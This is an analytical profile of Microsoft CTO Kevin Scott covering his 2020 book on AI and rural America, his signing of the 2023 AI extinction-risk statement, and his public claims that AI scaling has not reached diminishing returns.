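# Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, on AI risk and scaling

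## Scott's role at Microsoft and his 2020 book, Reprogramming the American Dream

Kevin Scott (born 1972) is an American software engineer who has been Microsoft's chief technology officer since January 2017. He was the main architect of the company's partnership with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that lists the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Reprogramming the American Dream*, his 2020 book about AI, focuses on the economy of rural America.

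Scott grew up in Gladys, a farming community in Virginia. He studied computer science at Lynchburg College and Wake Forest University. He also completed most of a doctorate at the University of Virginia, according to his official Microsoft biography, *Kevin Scott*. He worked on search and advertising at Google, ran engineering and operations at AdMob, a mobile advertising firm that Google bought for $750 million, and spent six years at LinkedIn. Microsoft made him CTO soon after it acquired LinkedIn.

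In a 2024 staff memo that Microsoft published, chief executive Satya Nadella called Scott "CTO and EVP of AI" (executive vice president) and put him in charge of company-wide AI strategy, including partnerships. Scott's official biography lists him only as CTO. Business Insider's *Microsoft's AI Reboot Reshapes Satya Nadella's Leadership Team* (2026) reported in May that Nadella had replaced the senior leadership team with smaller groups. Scott was not among the five members of the new corporate leadership group, but he remained CTO and a close adviser to Nadella. In October, Stiffler (2026), in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*, reported two further departures from the senior ranks, neither of them Scott's.

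### The argument for AI in rural America

Harper Business published *Reprogramming the American Dream*, which Scott wrote with Greg Shaw, in April 2020. Scott opens with two stories that Americans hear about AI. Low- and middle-skilled workers hear "a grim tale of steadily increasing job destruction", a line Kirkus Reviews quoted in its review of the book, and professionals hear about convenience and higher productivity. Scott thought both stories were incomplete, though he had once half believed the first. In *Forward Thinking on artificial intelligence with Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott*, a 2020 McKinsey Global Institute podcast interview, he recalled thinking, after years in Silicon Valley, that "maybe these technologies weren't going to benefit people in rural America".

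Scott argues that many of the country's hardest problems are zero-sum because money and skilled people are limited, so politics becomes a fight over who gets them. In an academic review also titled *Reprogramming the American Dream*, Wolf quotes Scott's central claim that AI and automation can "create a new type of abundance" and so end that fight. For example, if machines made diagnosis cheap, one county could treat more patients without taking doctors from the next. Scott adds that AI "isn't a miracle" and cannot solve such problems alone. Abundance later became a larger part of his public case for building AI.

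He expects so much of AI because he regards it as a platform technology, like electrification or the internet, on which people build many others. His favourite comparison is the steam engine, which he used to explain what could go wrong in *A conversation with Kevin Scott, author of "Reprogramming the American Dream"*, an interview on Microsoft's blog. The first gains from steam went to people who had capital or expertise. Steam then disrupted the workforce before engines eventually became a tool that anyone could use. Scott expected AI to become such a tool too. He left open how the transition would go, and his remedy for it was to spread access to the tools as early as possible.

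Scott built his first machine learning system in the early 2000s, using a stack of graduate textbooks and six months of coding. He told Microsoft's interviewer that by 2020 a motivated high school student could do the same project in perhaps a weekend. He expected instructing computers to shift from programming to teaching, which most people already know how to do.

Automation "is just as efficient no matter where it's running geographically", Scott told James Manyika of the McKinsey Global Institute, so a small plant in rural Virginia can compete in a world market. He also cited the economist Enrico Moretti's estimate that one high-skilled job can create five lower-skilled ones in the same community. His model is the German *Mittelstand*, the small and medium-sized firms that combine highly trained workers with advanced machinery and sell into narrow markets. The weakness in this argument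 is that automation removes a handicap from Gladys but gives it no advantage over any other town that can buy the same machines.

Whether the jobs appear also depends on how employers use the technology. Scott wants them to use AI to extend what workers can do. He regards replacing staff to save money as a failure of imagination and bad for the firm. In a passage that Wolf quotes, he says that "no business has ever thrived over long periods" by cutting costs alone.

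### The evidence from Campbell County

Scott tested these ideas by going home. In the first chapter of *Reprogramming the American Dream*, available in Perlego's online edition, he drives through Campbell County to see people he grew up with.

Scott stopped first at a sod farm run by the brothers W.B. and Allan Bass, whose family had worked the same land for five generations, mostly growing tobacco. Tobacco prices plummeted after Congress ended the federal price-support programme in 2004, and by 2008 the brothers had given up the crop. When Scott visited, they sold turf for building sites and golf courses and grew some soybeans. They used a harvester that rolled and stacked the sod, which took Allan forty hours of training, and had recently fitted satellite positioning to their sprayers. Drones with trained image recognition could one day find insects, disease and irrigation faults across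 the fields. The brothers thought people still did that best, but they would rather use their few workers to expand the farm than have them walk mile after mile. They complained that self-driving tractors were hard to repair, because an ordinary farmer could not see what had broken and Allan lost hours finding out.

Scott's friend Sheri Denton Guthrie manages the books at a nursing home in Brookneal. The home's income depends on scores that staff build up by logging minutes of therapy, doctors' visits and other services. Scott suggests that robots could enter data, hand out medicines and even treat wounds. Guthrie thought her own generation might accept that, but the current residents would not: "They'd beat the robot with a cane." She worried about the privacy of records, after hackers had breached the home's health insurer, and about reports that didn't line up when printed.

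The last stop is a company that makes precision plastic parts in an abandoned textile mill. Scott told McKinsey Global Institute that businesses like those he saw at home would not exist without automation.

These visits support the claim that people in declining places adopt advanced tools when the tools pay, but they are weak evidence for the larger claim. Scott was visiting friends who had stayed and were still in work, and he did not look for firms that had failed. By his own account, automation helped destroy the textile jobs that once filled the mill. Also, most of the technology in the chapter is ordinary automation, with AI as the next step. Scott conceded in the podcast that what he had seen was "just anecdotes".

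Later chapters add more examples. *Local Boy Makes Code* (Mullin, 2020), a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, describes one from rural Iowa, where a private firm opened an office to train young software engineers and residents approved a $35 million bond for a new high school and a community college, which would jointly run a career academy. Publishers Weekly's *Reprogramming the American Dream* (2019) notes that Scott also interviewed a lumber company manager who believed that robots would improve his employees' ability to do a "rough and dirty job", without replacing them, and so lengthen their careers.

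### What Scott wanted governments and companies to do

Broadband comes first among Scott's proposals. He told McKinsey Global Institute it was "just shameful" that the country had not already solved the problem of access. He listed vocational education alongside broadband, and wanted middle and high schools to teach the basic ideas of machine learning. McLaughlin (2020), in *Reprogramming the American Dream*, a short notice for a technology policy think tank, summarizes the attitude behind these proposals by saying that lawmakers should equip rural people to use technology rather than assume they need protection from it. Scott also wanted rural founders to have better access to venture capital.

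Mullin found Scott's broader views on economic policy fairly typical of an American technology entrepreneur. Scott trusts markets and warns that minimum wage laws and taxes on robots may have unintended effects. He also favours a strong social safety net and heavy public spending on education and infrastructure.

Scott's largest proposal is for public research. In the book he argues that government investment can spur private innovation, citing the DARPA Grand Challenge, a series of prize contests run by the Pentagon's research agency that drew graduate students into work on self-driving vehicles. In interviews that spring and summer he went further and suggested a programme on the scale of Apollo, aimed at health care rather than AI as such. *Keeping the Dream Alive* (Hackford, 2020), an account of Scott's talk at the Computer History Museum, quotes the goal as "ubiquitous high-quality healthcare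 for virtually zero cost" for everyone in the world.

Scott estimated that his health programme would cost about 2 per cent of GDP for a handful of years, which he called "not a huge amount". Manyika's reply in the same interview suggests otherwise. He said that all federal research spending peaked at close to 2 per cent of GDP in 1964 and had fallen to about 0.6 per cent by 2020. Scott's programme would therefore have cost roughly three times what the government was then spending on all research.

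Scott's main principle for the industry, Mullin reports, is that anyone, and ideally everyone, should be able to take part in developing and governing AI. Scott also proposed a formal code of ethics for AI practitioners, like those of law and medicine. Reviewers disagreed about how large a role the book gives government. Wolf wrote that policy "plays a starring role", with spending, tax incentives and regulation. Kirkus Reviews saw little role for government beyond generous tax breaks and found that the book emphasized entrepreneurs and local initiative. Probably the best explanation of the disagreement comes from Cudd (2020), who writes in *From Rural America to Silicon Valley* that Scott gives government a major role but too few details of how it would carry it out.

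### The critics and the record on jobs

The Publishers Weekly reviewer accepted that broadband and tax incentives could help AI-driven manufacturers grow in the heartland, but found too little detail behind Scott's confidence that displaced workers could retrain for AI-related jobs. The reviewer wrote that his optimism "never quite coheres" into an argument for saving American employment on a large scale. Kirkus Reviews praised his description of rural decline but said his solutions "break little new ground".

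Scott grants in the book that automation replaces jobs, but argues that it frees people for other and perhaps more fulfilling work. He also argues that AI creates demand for labour, because designing and training machine learning systems takes a great deal of human effort, as does the infrastructure under them. Mullin thought this point particularly relevant to machine learning, the field Scott knew best.

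It was already becoming less secure in 2020. Much of the human effort in older systems went into labelling examples for a model to learn from. In the interview with McKinsey Global Institute, Scott was enthusiastic about a newer kind of model that learns from raw data and needs "very little or, in some cases, no supervision". Engineers still had to build the systems and their data centres, but the new method reduced the labelling, which was the work a person without an engineering degree could most easily have done.

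Evidence from 2026 on the book's hopes for employment is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...", found employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs 19 per cent below that of their peers. This is awkward for Scott's plan, since the Iowa academy and the school courses he wanted prepare young people for first jobs in technology. Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics in "StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline" (November 2026). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so AI is unlikely to explain the whole decline. The grim story that Scott set out to correct has therefore not come true across the workforce, but neither study shows that the new jobs he forecast have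 appeared in places that had lost their old ones.

### AI risk in the book and the interviews of 2020

Scott raises catastrophic risk in the first paragraph of the first chapter. He mentions Stephen Hawking's warnings and Elon Musk's remark to a meeting of governors that AI poses "an existential threat" to civilisation, and he writes that when Musk speaks, he listens. Two paragraphs later, when he explains why he has driven home, the warnings he means to test are about "the future of jobs and artificial intelligence". The farm, the nursing home and the plastics plant can help him test claims about employment, but not whether AI threatens civilisation.

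The rest of the book seems to keep to that choice. Mullin writes that Scott "tips his hat" to the fear of an existential threat and confines most of his analysis to narrow AI, systems that each solve one well-defined problem. Cudd notes that Scott distinguishes such systems from artificial general intelligence (AGI), the more humanlike kind in stories of robots taking over the planet. The reviews by Wolf, Kirkus Reviews and Publishers Weekly discuss jobs, regions and policy but do not mention existential risk, which suggests that the book gives it little space.

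One reason may be that Scott thought AGI was far off. According to Hackford, he said at the Computer History Museum in April 2020 that research had not advanced much on common-sense reasoning or general intelligence. When Manyika asked him how close AGI was, Scott gave no date. He said it was "unclear exactly how many problems of intelligence you can solve" with more data and computing power, which was more guarded than his later position on larger models. He added that people tend to think less of a milestone once a machine has passed it. Computers had beaten chess grandmasters, and people still played chess against each other.

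Manyika also asked him about misuse and other risks of the technology. Scott compared them to software bugs. He said programmers had learned over some sixty years that they could not find every bug, so they developed ways to catch the common ones and limit the damage from the rest, and machine learning would need the same. He described Microsoft's internal review of "sensitive uses", which checks products for fairness, privacy and transparency, and tools that detect bias in training data. He did not mention the risk of a system escaping its makers' control. The comparison suits faults that engineers can find and repair after release, but it is much less helpful for the kind of failure Musk had warned the governors about, which nobody would be able to repair afterwards.

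## Signing the May 2023 statement on extinction risk

Scott signed a warning of AI catastrophe three years after setting such warnings aside in *Reprogramming the American Dream*. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, published the one-sentence statement with a list of signatories on 30 May 2023. In it, the signatories call reducing the danger of human extinction by AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and they give pandemics and nuclear war as examples.

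### The sentence and its signatories

The extinction statement is 22 words long. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, wanted to unite experts who shared a general worry about powerful AI but disagreed about the specific dangers and remedies. He told the New York Times that he had decided against a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because a long list dilutes the message (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). He also thought that people might object to small details in a longer text.

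Signatories accepted that the risk is real enough to work on, that people can reduce it, and that it belongs among the world's main concerns. They did not have to give a probability or a date, explain how AI might kill everyone, or support any law, treaty or limit on research. The word "alongside" leaves open whether extinction from AI is as likely or as urgent as nuclear war. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which was not part of the statement Scott signed, went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War".

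According to the short preface to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, experts found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers hoped to open up discussion. They also wanted to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took some of these risks seriously, so that worried researchers would know how many others shared their concern. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed such fears only in private. He was referring to future systems, and said that nobody thought ChatGPT or GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, posed this kind of danger.

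More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day it was published. They included the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

Scott appears on the list as "CTO, Microsoft" under "Other Notable Figures", along with Altman and Bill Gates. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, is listed next, though the organisers classed him as an AI scientist. James Manyika, who had interviewed Scott in 2020, signed as a Google executive. Mustafa Suleyman, who then headed the start-up Inflection AI and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI, also signed. Satya Nadella is not among the prominent signatories listed with Scott.

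The organisers first showed the statement to a few well-known experts, including Hinton. It then reached the major AI companies, where some employees signed it. The Center for AI Safety verified signatories by email or personal contact, so Scott's name is unlikely to be there by mistake. The list is evidence that two of Microsoft's most senior technical people endorsed the statement. Scott's job title is there to identify him and does not mean that Microsoft endorsed it too.

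### What Scott said in 2023

One week before the statement appeared, Scott spoke at Build, Microsoft's annual conference for developers. He presented tools for making copilots and plugins that would let these assistants book flights, order meals and schedule meetings. "We actually believe that the world should be full of these copilots," he said in an interview with Albergotti (2023), in *The man who put Microsoft in the AI lead*. The safety work Albergotti described concerned the products themselves. Scott was working on ways to stop hackers from inserting malware into plugins and to stop users from provoking erratic responses from Bing's chatbot.

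Scott spoke at greater length that month on No Priors, a podcast hosted by the investors Sarah Guo and Elad Gil. They recorded the episode, *Going Full Send on AI and the (Positive) Impact of AI*, the week Altman testified to the US Senate, about two weeks before the statement came out. Scott does not mention extinction in it, though Guo gave him an opening when she asked what he would put in a new chapter of his book after three eventful years. He answered that public discussion was missing too many opportunities to use AI for good, such as free individual tutoring for every student in the world. He called the articles on responsible AI and regulation important, but wanted a few about the benefits as well.

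Near the end, Gil praised OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others for taking safety seriously from early on. Scott agreed, saying that even if he set aside his job and thought only as a "Citizen of the World", he was "not worried" that his competitors would do something unsafe. This is hard to reconcile with a common argument that extinction risk is urgent because competition pushes companies to release systems before they understand them. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, made a version of that argument after the statement appeared. In a remark repeated in IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in 'risk of extinction'*, she said executives were warning that their technology could wipe out humanity, "yet they continue to work on it because of competitive pressures".

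Scott's remark does not strictly contradict his signature. He vouched only for the companies Gil had named, and a person can trust those companies and still fear other developers, or fear that careful engineers will fail at a hard problem. But he did not say he had either worry. Two weeks later, he and the heads of several of those companies had signed the same warning about the risk of extinction from AI.

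He also said nothing about a pause. In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the development of the largest AI models. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it, including Elon Musk, but few came from the leading AI companies. Microsoft's leaders did not sign it and rejected a voluntary pause. Scott said on No Priors that Microsoft saw no reason to stop wanting bigger models, but he was comparing open and closed systems, not answering the letter. He also admitted that the speed of change was disconcerting. He said he was probably in one of the better positions to feel in control, and yet "I'm not in control at all of the pace". He meant that the field was hard to keep up with, and he did not suggest slowing it down.

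Scott's next long interview was in September, at the Code Conference in California. In *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on how AI and art will coexist*, an interview for The Verge, Patel asked about Bing's market share, the supply of Nvidia chips, the price of Copilot and ways to label AI-generated content. Five audience members then asked about specialist knowledge, musicians' royalties, the use of published work in training, a poor travel article on Microsoft's news site, and who judges the quality of AI content. Neither Scott nor his questioners mentioned the extinction statement, which was then four months old.

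Scott does not seem to have explained publicly why he signed. Only one of these three interviews, Patel's, took place after he signed, and the organisers listed the signatories without giving their individual reasons. Any motive others ascribe to him is therefore an inference from his position or from what other signatories said.

### Competing explanations of the executives' signatures

Hendrycks believed the executives were sincere. He said many people in the field had such fears, and the statement let them say so together safely. The obvious objection is that they kept building the technology. Altman answered in his Senate testimony that the technology could "go quite wrong" and that his company wanted to work with the government to prevent it. Shortly before the statement, he and two colleagues had proposed an international AI safety body modelled on the agency that oversees nuclear energy.

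Scott may have signed the statement sincerely, since he had mentioned such warnings at the start of his book. He could also have signed honestly while thinking extinction very unlikely, since even a small chance of losing everyone may deserve a lot of attention. However, his interviews from May do not show that he was thinking much about the subject, and he passed up a clear chance to raise it when Guo asked about the book.

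Meyer (2023) gave a more cynical explanation in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*. He thought the statement's lack of detail was a large part of its appeal to Altman and Amodei, because the statement made their technology sound powerful and avoided "any concrete actions that could limit the A.I. leaders' future options". Opponents were also suspicious of Altman's support for government licences for the makers of the largest models, which they said could give a handful of companies a monopoly in practice.

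Hendrycks said he had left out policies to keep the coalition together, and hoped the statement would inspire more thought about them. The list of signatories is a better answer to Meyer, because it includes professors with no AI product to sell, specialists in pandemics and nuclear weapons, and Hinton, who had just left Google so that he could speak freely. Their signatures make it implausible that the whole exercise was marketing, but they don't help in judging the executives, who could have signed for different reasons.

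There is little evidence that Scott wanted to shut out competitors. He supported regulation in general terms that month, but he did not call for licences either on No Priors or in his interview with Albergotti. He also told Gil that he was excited by open-source models, which anyone can download and run, and described playing with one the day before. His main reservation was how their developers would handle safety. He would have had little reason to praise small rivals' work if he hoped to use fear of extinction against them. Meyer's other point is harder to dismiss in Scott's case, because Microsoft could endorse the whole statement without changing the plans Scott had announced at Build.

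Other critics objected to the subject itself. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about the "real harms" that companies were already doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Meyer made a similar complaint, citing propaganda and bias, and feared that AI would damage society slowly, as he thought social media had. IT Brew cited an analysis in which the Tow Center, a journalism research institute, found that the press gave existential risk too much attention compared with problems such as inequality.

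The organisers replied that society can do both. Their press release called it crucial to address the harms people were already suffering, and Hendrycks listed malicious use and misinformation among the immediate problems. Meyer asked Bill McKibben, the environmental writer, why he had risked drawing attention away from the climate by signing. McKibben answered that he had seen the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier, and hoped it might deal with one such problem in time.

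Apart from signing the statement, Scott did little to turn the conversation towards extinction. His interviews in 2023 were about jobs, copyright, spam and product security, topics much closer to what Bender wanted executives to discuss. But her complaint was about public attention as a whole, and a warning with Scott's name and title on it could draw reporters towards the distant danger of extinction even if he never spoke about it again.

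### Later appeals to ban or slow AI development

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went further than the 2023 statement by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. Scott's position on the ban is unclear. Signing the 2023 statement did not commit him to supporting one, since a person can consider extinction risk a global priority and still prefer testing or safety research to a ban.

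Suleyman, who by then worked at Microsoft, shows how much the two positions can differ. He had said that "we shouldn't be inventing" superintelligence until someone could prove it safe, which is close to what the institute asked for. Yet Euronews (2025) reported that neither he nor Altman had signed.

In 2026 the debate shifted to the speed of AI development. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Within days Amodei published a plan to slow development that included giving independent evaluators permanent access inside his company.

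Nadella responded on 13 September. In a post quoted in IANS's *AI not worth pursuing unless it helps humanity* (2026), he wrote that AI that was not helping humanity and under human control was "not worth pursuing". He welcomed "deliberate pacing" and evaluators embedded in AI companies. He also wrote that the industry needed to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI", and he opposed leaving advanced capabilities to a handful of organisations. Compton (2026) noted in *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* that Nadella also wanted businesses to have more control over the models they use. That would suit Microsoft, which sells businesses access to many models.

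A staff memo the next day was more specific about safety. In it, Nadella compared pacing to the research and testing that come before any product release, according to *微软CEO纳德拉发布警告：AI必须处于人类控制之下* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网. He wrote that as the risks rose, people should take as much time as they needed, or the company would lose its permission to operate anyway. In October he urged an emergency brake for AI, Leong (2026) reported in *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI*.

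Suleyman wanted the leading companies to coordinate by telling "responsible third parties" how capable their models were. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, asked him about an estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, that AI has more than a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity. Suleyman called that "not really a helpful frame", although he had signed the extinction statement. He preferred to talk about control, and said nobody should build something they could not control. He would not say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact. Abhijith M B (2026), in *Really, really nervous*, pointed out that by November Suleyman was calling the use of AI to improve AI a dangerous capability while Microsoft continued to add AI agents to Windows.

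Scott seems to have taken no public part in the debate over pacing. The simplest explanation is the division of work at Microsoft, where Suleyman leads the development of the company's own models and Nadella speaks for the company as a whole. Scott's silence is therefore poor evidence that he has changed his mind since 2023. But it does make his position harder to determine than those of Nadella and Suleyman, who have both named measures they would accept, such as outside testing and disclosure to third parties. The sentence Scott signed included no such measures.

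## Scott's claim that scaling has not hit diminishing returns

Scott has said far more in public about scaling than about extinction. Between May 2024 and March 2025 he told developers, investors and podcast listeners that building larger AI models had not yet reached diminishing returns. The extinction statement was about future systems, and with this claim he was predicting that much more capable ones were coming. He had given James Manyika a more guarded answer in 2020.

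### How Scott came to bet on scale

When Scott became CTO in 2017, his job was to look across Microsoft and the industry for things the company would regret not doing two or three years later. His main concern was slow progress on AI, he recalled in July 2024 in *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on How Far Scaling Laws Will Extend*, a podcast interview with two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. Microsoft was already spending heavily on AI but had spread the money over many projects. Scott thought this could not work in a field where each serious bet needed exponentially more data and compute.

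In 2018 Google published a paper on BERT, a language model that did well at many tasks. Scott called it "a real crystallization" of his belief that Microsoft had to speed up. He reorganised the company's AI work soon afterwards, and Microsoft made its first deal with OpenAI about a year later.

Scott was impressed by how many uses large language models had. At Google he had run a team whose models predicted which ads people would click. The models worked extremely well, but each did a single job, so no other product could share the cost of training it. A large language model could translate, judge the sentiment of a text and do many other tasks, and larger models were better at applying what they had learned to new tasks.

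OpenAI shared this belief and, Scott said, had carefully analysed how such abilities emerged with scale, backed by experiments. It could also estimate the cost of testing whether the next model met the forecast. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Scott told Sequoia that GPT-3, which followed, was "on forecast", and he implied that GPT-4 was too. He did not say what the forecasts were, so his listeners could not tell how close the results had come or whether OpenAI had predicted error scores or practical abilities.

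Fear of Google is more prominent in documents from the time. On 12 June 2019 Scott sent Nadella and Bill Gates an email titled *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), which later became public in the US government's antitrust case against Google. He admitted that he had been "highly dismissive" while OpenAI and Google's laboratories competed at game-playing systems, and called this a mistake. He grew worried when they turned the same infrastructure to language. Microsoft needed about six months to train its own copy of the larger BERT model, which had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), even with Google's design to work from. Google, meanwhile, had had a year to put BERT into products and move on to bigger models. Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale". Nadella copied in the chief financial officer,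 Amy Hood, and replied that this was why he wanted to do the deal (Confino, 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*).

That month Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board for the $1 billion. They warned in their memo that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results, according to GeekWire's May 2026 coverage of Scott's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Scott also wanted a customer whose demands on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, would show the company what infrastructure to build.

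Scott had been much less enthusiastic a year earlier. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes emails from 2018 in which he was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI" and complained that OpenAI was treating Microsoft as a supply of interchangeable chips. He could have doubted that AGI was near and still believed in larger models, and the court released the 2019 email with heavy redactions, so he may also have argued from scaling there. But catching up with Google was reason enough to invest, even if he was unsure how far scaling would go.

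### What a scaling law predicts

Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of many sizes at OpenAI and measured how well each predicted the next piece of a text. The error fell smoothly as the models, the data and the compute grew. When researchers divide the compute efficiently between model size and data, the relation is roughly:

error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

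Ten times the compute therefore cuts the error by about 11%, and a hundred times cuts it by about 21%. Halving the error takes roughly a million times the compute.

For example, suppose a $10 million training run gives an error of 1.00 and the price of compute stays the same. A $100 million run would bring the error down to 0.89, and a $1 billion run to 0.79. The first step costs an extra $90 million and removes 0.11 of error. The second costs an extra $900 million and removes 0.10, so the return per dollar falls to about an eleventh of what it was, even though the scaling law holds perfectly.

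Cheaper computing offsets some of this. Scott told Sequoia Capital that Nvidia's A100 chip gave 3 to 3.5 times as much performance for the money as its predecessor. Better training methods help too. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), a research update from the AI start-up Magic, reports matching an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with about a fiftieth of the compute. Magic also published the errors on computer code for four of its own runs, whose labelled compute rises tenfold each time: 0.246, 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194. The three steps cut the error by about 10, 9 and 4 per cent. The small last step may mean that the curve is flattening, but it depends on a single run, and the labels give only a rough idea of the compute used.

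Scott is instead talking about what each new generation of models can do. He told Sequoia that the next generation would almost certainly be better at whatever was too expensive or too fragile to use at the time, and that "more complicated things will become possible". A small fall in average error can go with a large gain in ability, because most words in a text are easy to predict and the improvement may come in the few that need reasoning, such as the answer to a sum. So each extra dollar can reduce error by less while models become much more useful.

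Usefulness has no agreed unit, and Scott has not proposed one. At different times he has judged it by the systems' ability, price and power consumption. His claim is therefore less precise than a scaling law, and the practical way to test it is to see whether each new generation can do things that the previous ones could not.

### The claim from May 2024 to March 2025

At Microsoft's Build conference in May 2024, Scott illustrated the growth in scale with a shark, an orca and a blue whale. The whale stood for the system then training OpenAI's next model. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, interviewed him afterwards and asked for his "scaling pitch". Scott replied that the abilities of frontier models were improving exponentially and that he did not think they had approached diminishing returns. When Thompson asked why he was so confident about the largest models,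 Scott said he could not answer fully without revealing things he preferred to keep private.

He was blunter in July, when he told Sequoia, "Despite what other people think, we're not at diminishing marginal returns on scale up." He said progress was exponential, but people could sample it only every couple of years because it takes that long to build a supercomputer and train a model on it. He could not say when the next sample would arrive or exactly how good it would be.

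In September he told investors at a Goldman Sachs conference that AI systems were "demonstrably not" at the point of diminishing returns, according to Microsoft's transcript, *Goldman Sachs Communacopia + Technology* (2024). A few minutes later he went back to the weaker "I don't think". He also hoped that the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, would not be the last important discovery of its kind, since the human brain runs on 20 watts and is far more efficient than those models. But he thought progress did not have to wait for such a discovery.

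Scott qualified his claim most fully on 31 March 2025 on the podcast 20VC, hosted by the investor Harry Stebbings. The episode page, 20VC's *Kevin Scott, CTO @ Microsoft* (2025), lists "Why Scaling Laws are BS" among the topics, though Scott said nearly the opposite. 20VC (2025) used the same heading in its newsletter, above his remark that "I don't see the limit to the scaling laws". According to a Chinese transcript of the episode, 20VC's *微軟首席技術官Kevin Scott談AI世界中價值的流向* (2025), he rejected the idea that AI could scale without end. He expected that compute would eventually cost too much to justify making a model slightly smarter, especially if nobody knew whether users would benefit, but he could not yet see that point.

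This version of the claim is more useful because it makes the limit depend on what customers will pay for as well as on what engineers can build. *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence* (Nadella, 2026) has since discussed the same trade-off. It borrows the economist George Stigler's 1961 argument that people should search for information only until the cost of more searching outweighs the expected benefit. Nadella likewise wants companies to match the amount of intelligence they buy to the task. The best models can keep improving even while most tasks don't need models that good. Scott made a related point on 20VC, saying that the gap between what the best models could do and what people used them for had grown in two years. He returned to that gap in a June 2026 talk.

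He was less consistent about spending. In May 2024 he told Thompson that there was "relatively little downside in having an excess of compute", though he called the question theoretical because Microsoft did not have enough. Two months later he warned Sequoia that a rush of speculative money into infrastructure "probably ends the same way that many speculative infrastructure booms have ended". The two remarks can be reconciled if the danger is in building infrastructure before there are useful products. He wanted to see a lot of inference, because heavy use meant that companies had found products people wanted. He doubted that the market needed many frontier models of roughly equal ability, and compared a start-up that insisted on training its own model to an app developer who first builds a smartphone.

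### The sceptics' case in 2024 and Scott's replies

Scott's July interview drew a sceptical response. Slashdot's *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott Thinks LLM 'Scaling Laws' Will Hold Despite Criticism* reprinted a report by the technology site Ars Technica that some people in the field thought progress had levelled out. One reader commented that things "scale up until they don't", and that Scott had no way of knowing when that would be. Others thought that improvement had weakened after GPT-4, that developers had used up the available text, or that Scott had to believe in scaling because Microsoft had spent billions on it. The comments were anonymous, but better-informed people put similar points to Scott in person.

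Thompson pointed out that GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that month, was cheaper and faster than GPT-4 but worse at some things. Scott's answer to complaints of this kind was that small updates to an existing model are weak evidence of how good the next large one will be. He had watched Microsoft teams spend heavily on specialised models that slightly beat GPT-3, only for GPT-4 to make them obsolete. He advised developers to design products so that they could plug in a better model when it came, whether or not they expected one.

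That is sound advice under uncertainty, but it is weaker as evidence. If only a new generation of models counts, nobody can refute the claim for two years at a time. Scott's record of success consisted mainly of the jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, a short series for projecting an exponential trend. He may well have seen stronger evidence inside OpenAI and Microsoft, but his audience at Goldman Sachs had not, so "demonstrably" was too strong a word to use with them.

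Scott conceded more about data, telling Thompson that it was "already hard" and that everyone building the largest models struggled to find enough. His main answer was synthetic data, or training material that another model generates. It works best for code, because a machine can check whether a program runs and gives the right output. Microsoft had also trained Phi, a family of small models, partly on material written in the style of textbooks, and Scott took its success as a sign that the quality of data matters more than the quantity.

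Thompson then asked about the large middle ground of ordinary work, where no automatic check exists. Scott replied that people become experts by studying a limited set of textbooks and practising, so models should be able to as well. The brain's efficiency, which he stressed at Goldman Sachs, weakens this analogy, since people may learn from so little because they learn differently from models. On 20VC he admitted that the industry could not measure well how much a given piece of data adds to a model.

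DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, raised a further doubt because it seemed to show that a company could do well with much less compute. Scott told Stebbings that R1 continued a long trend. Each generation of hardware roughly doubled performance for the money, he said, and software improved it by more than that. He had already told developers at Build that GPT-4 had become 12 times cheaper to run since its launch. On this view, a company that learns to do more with each chip can still gain from having more chips.

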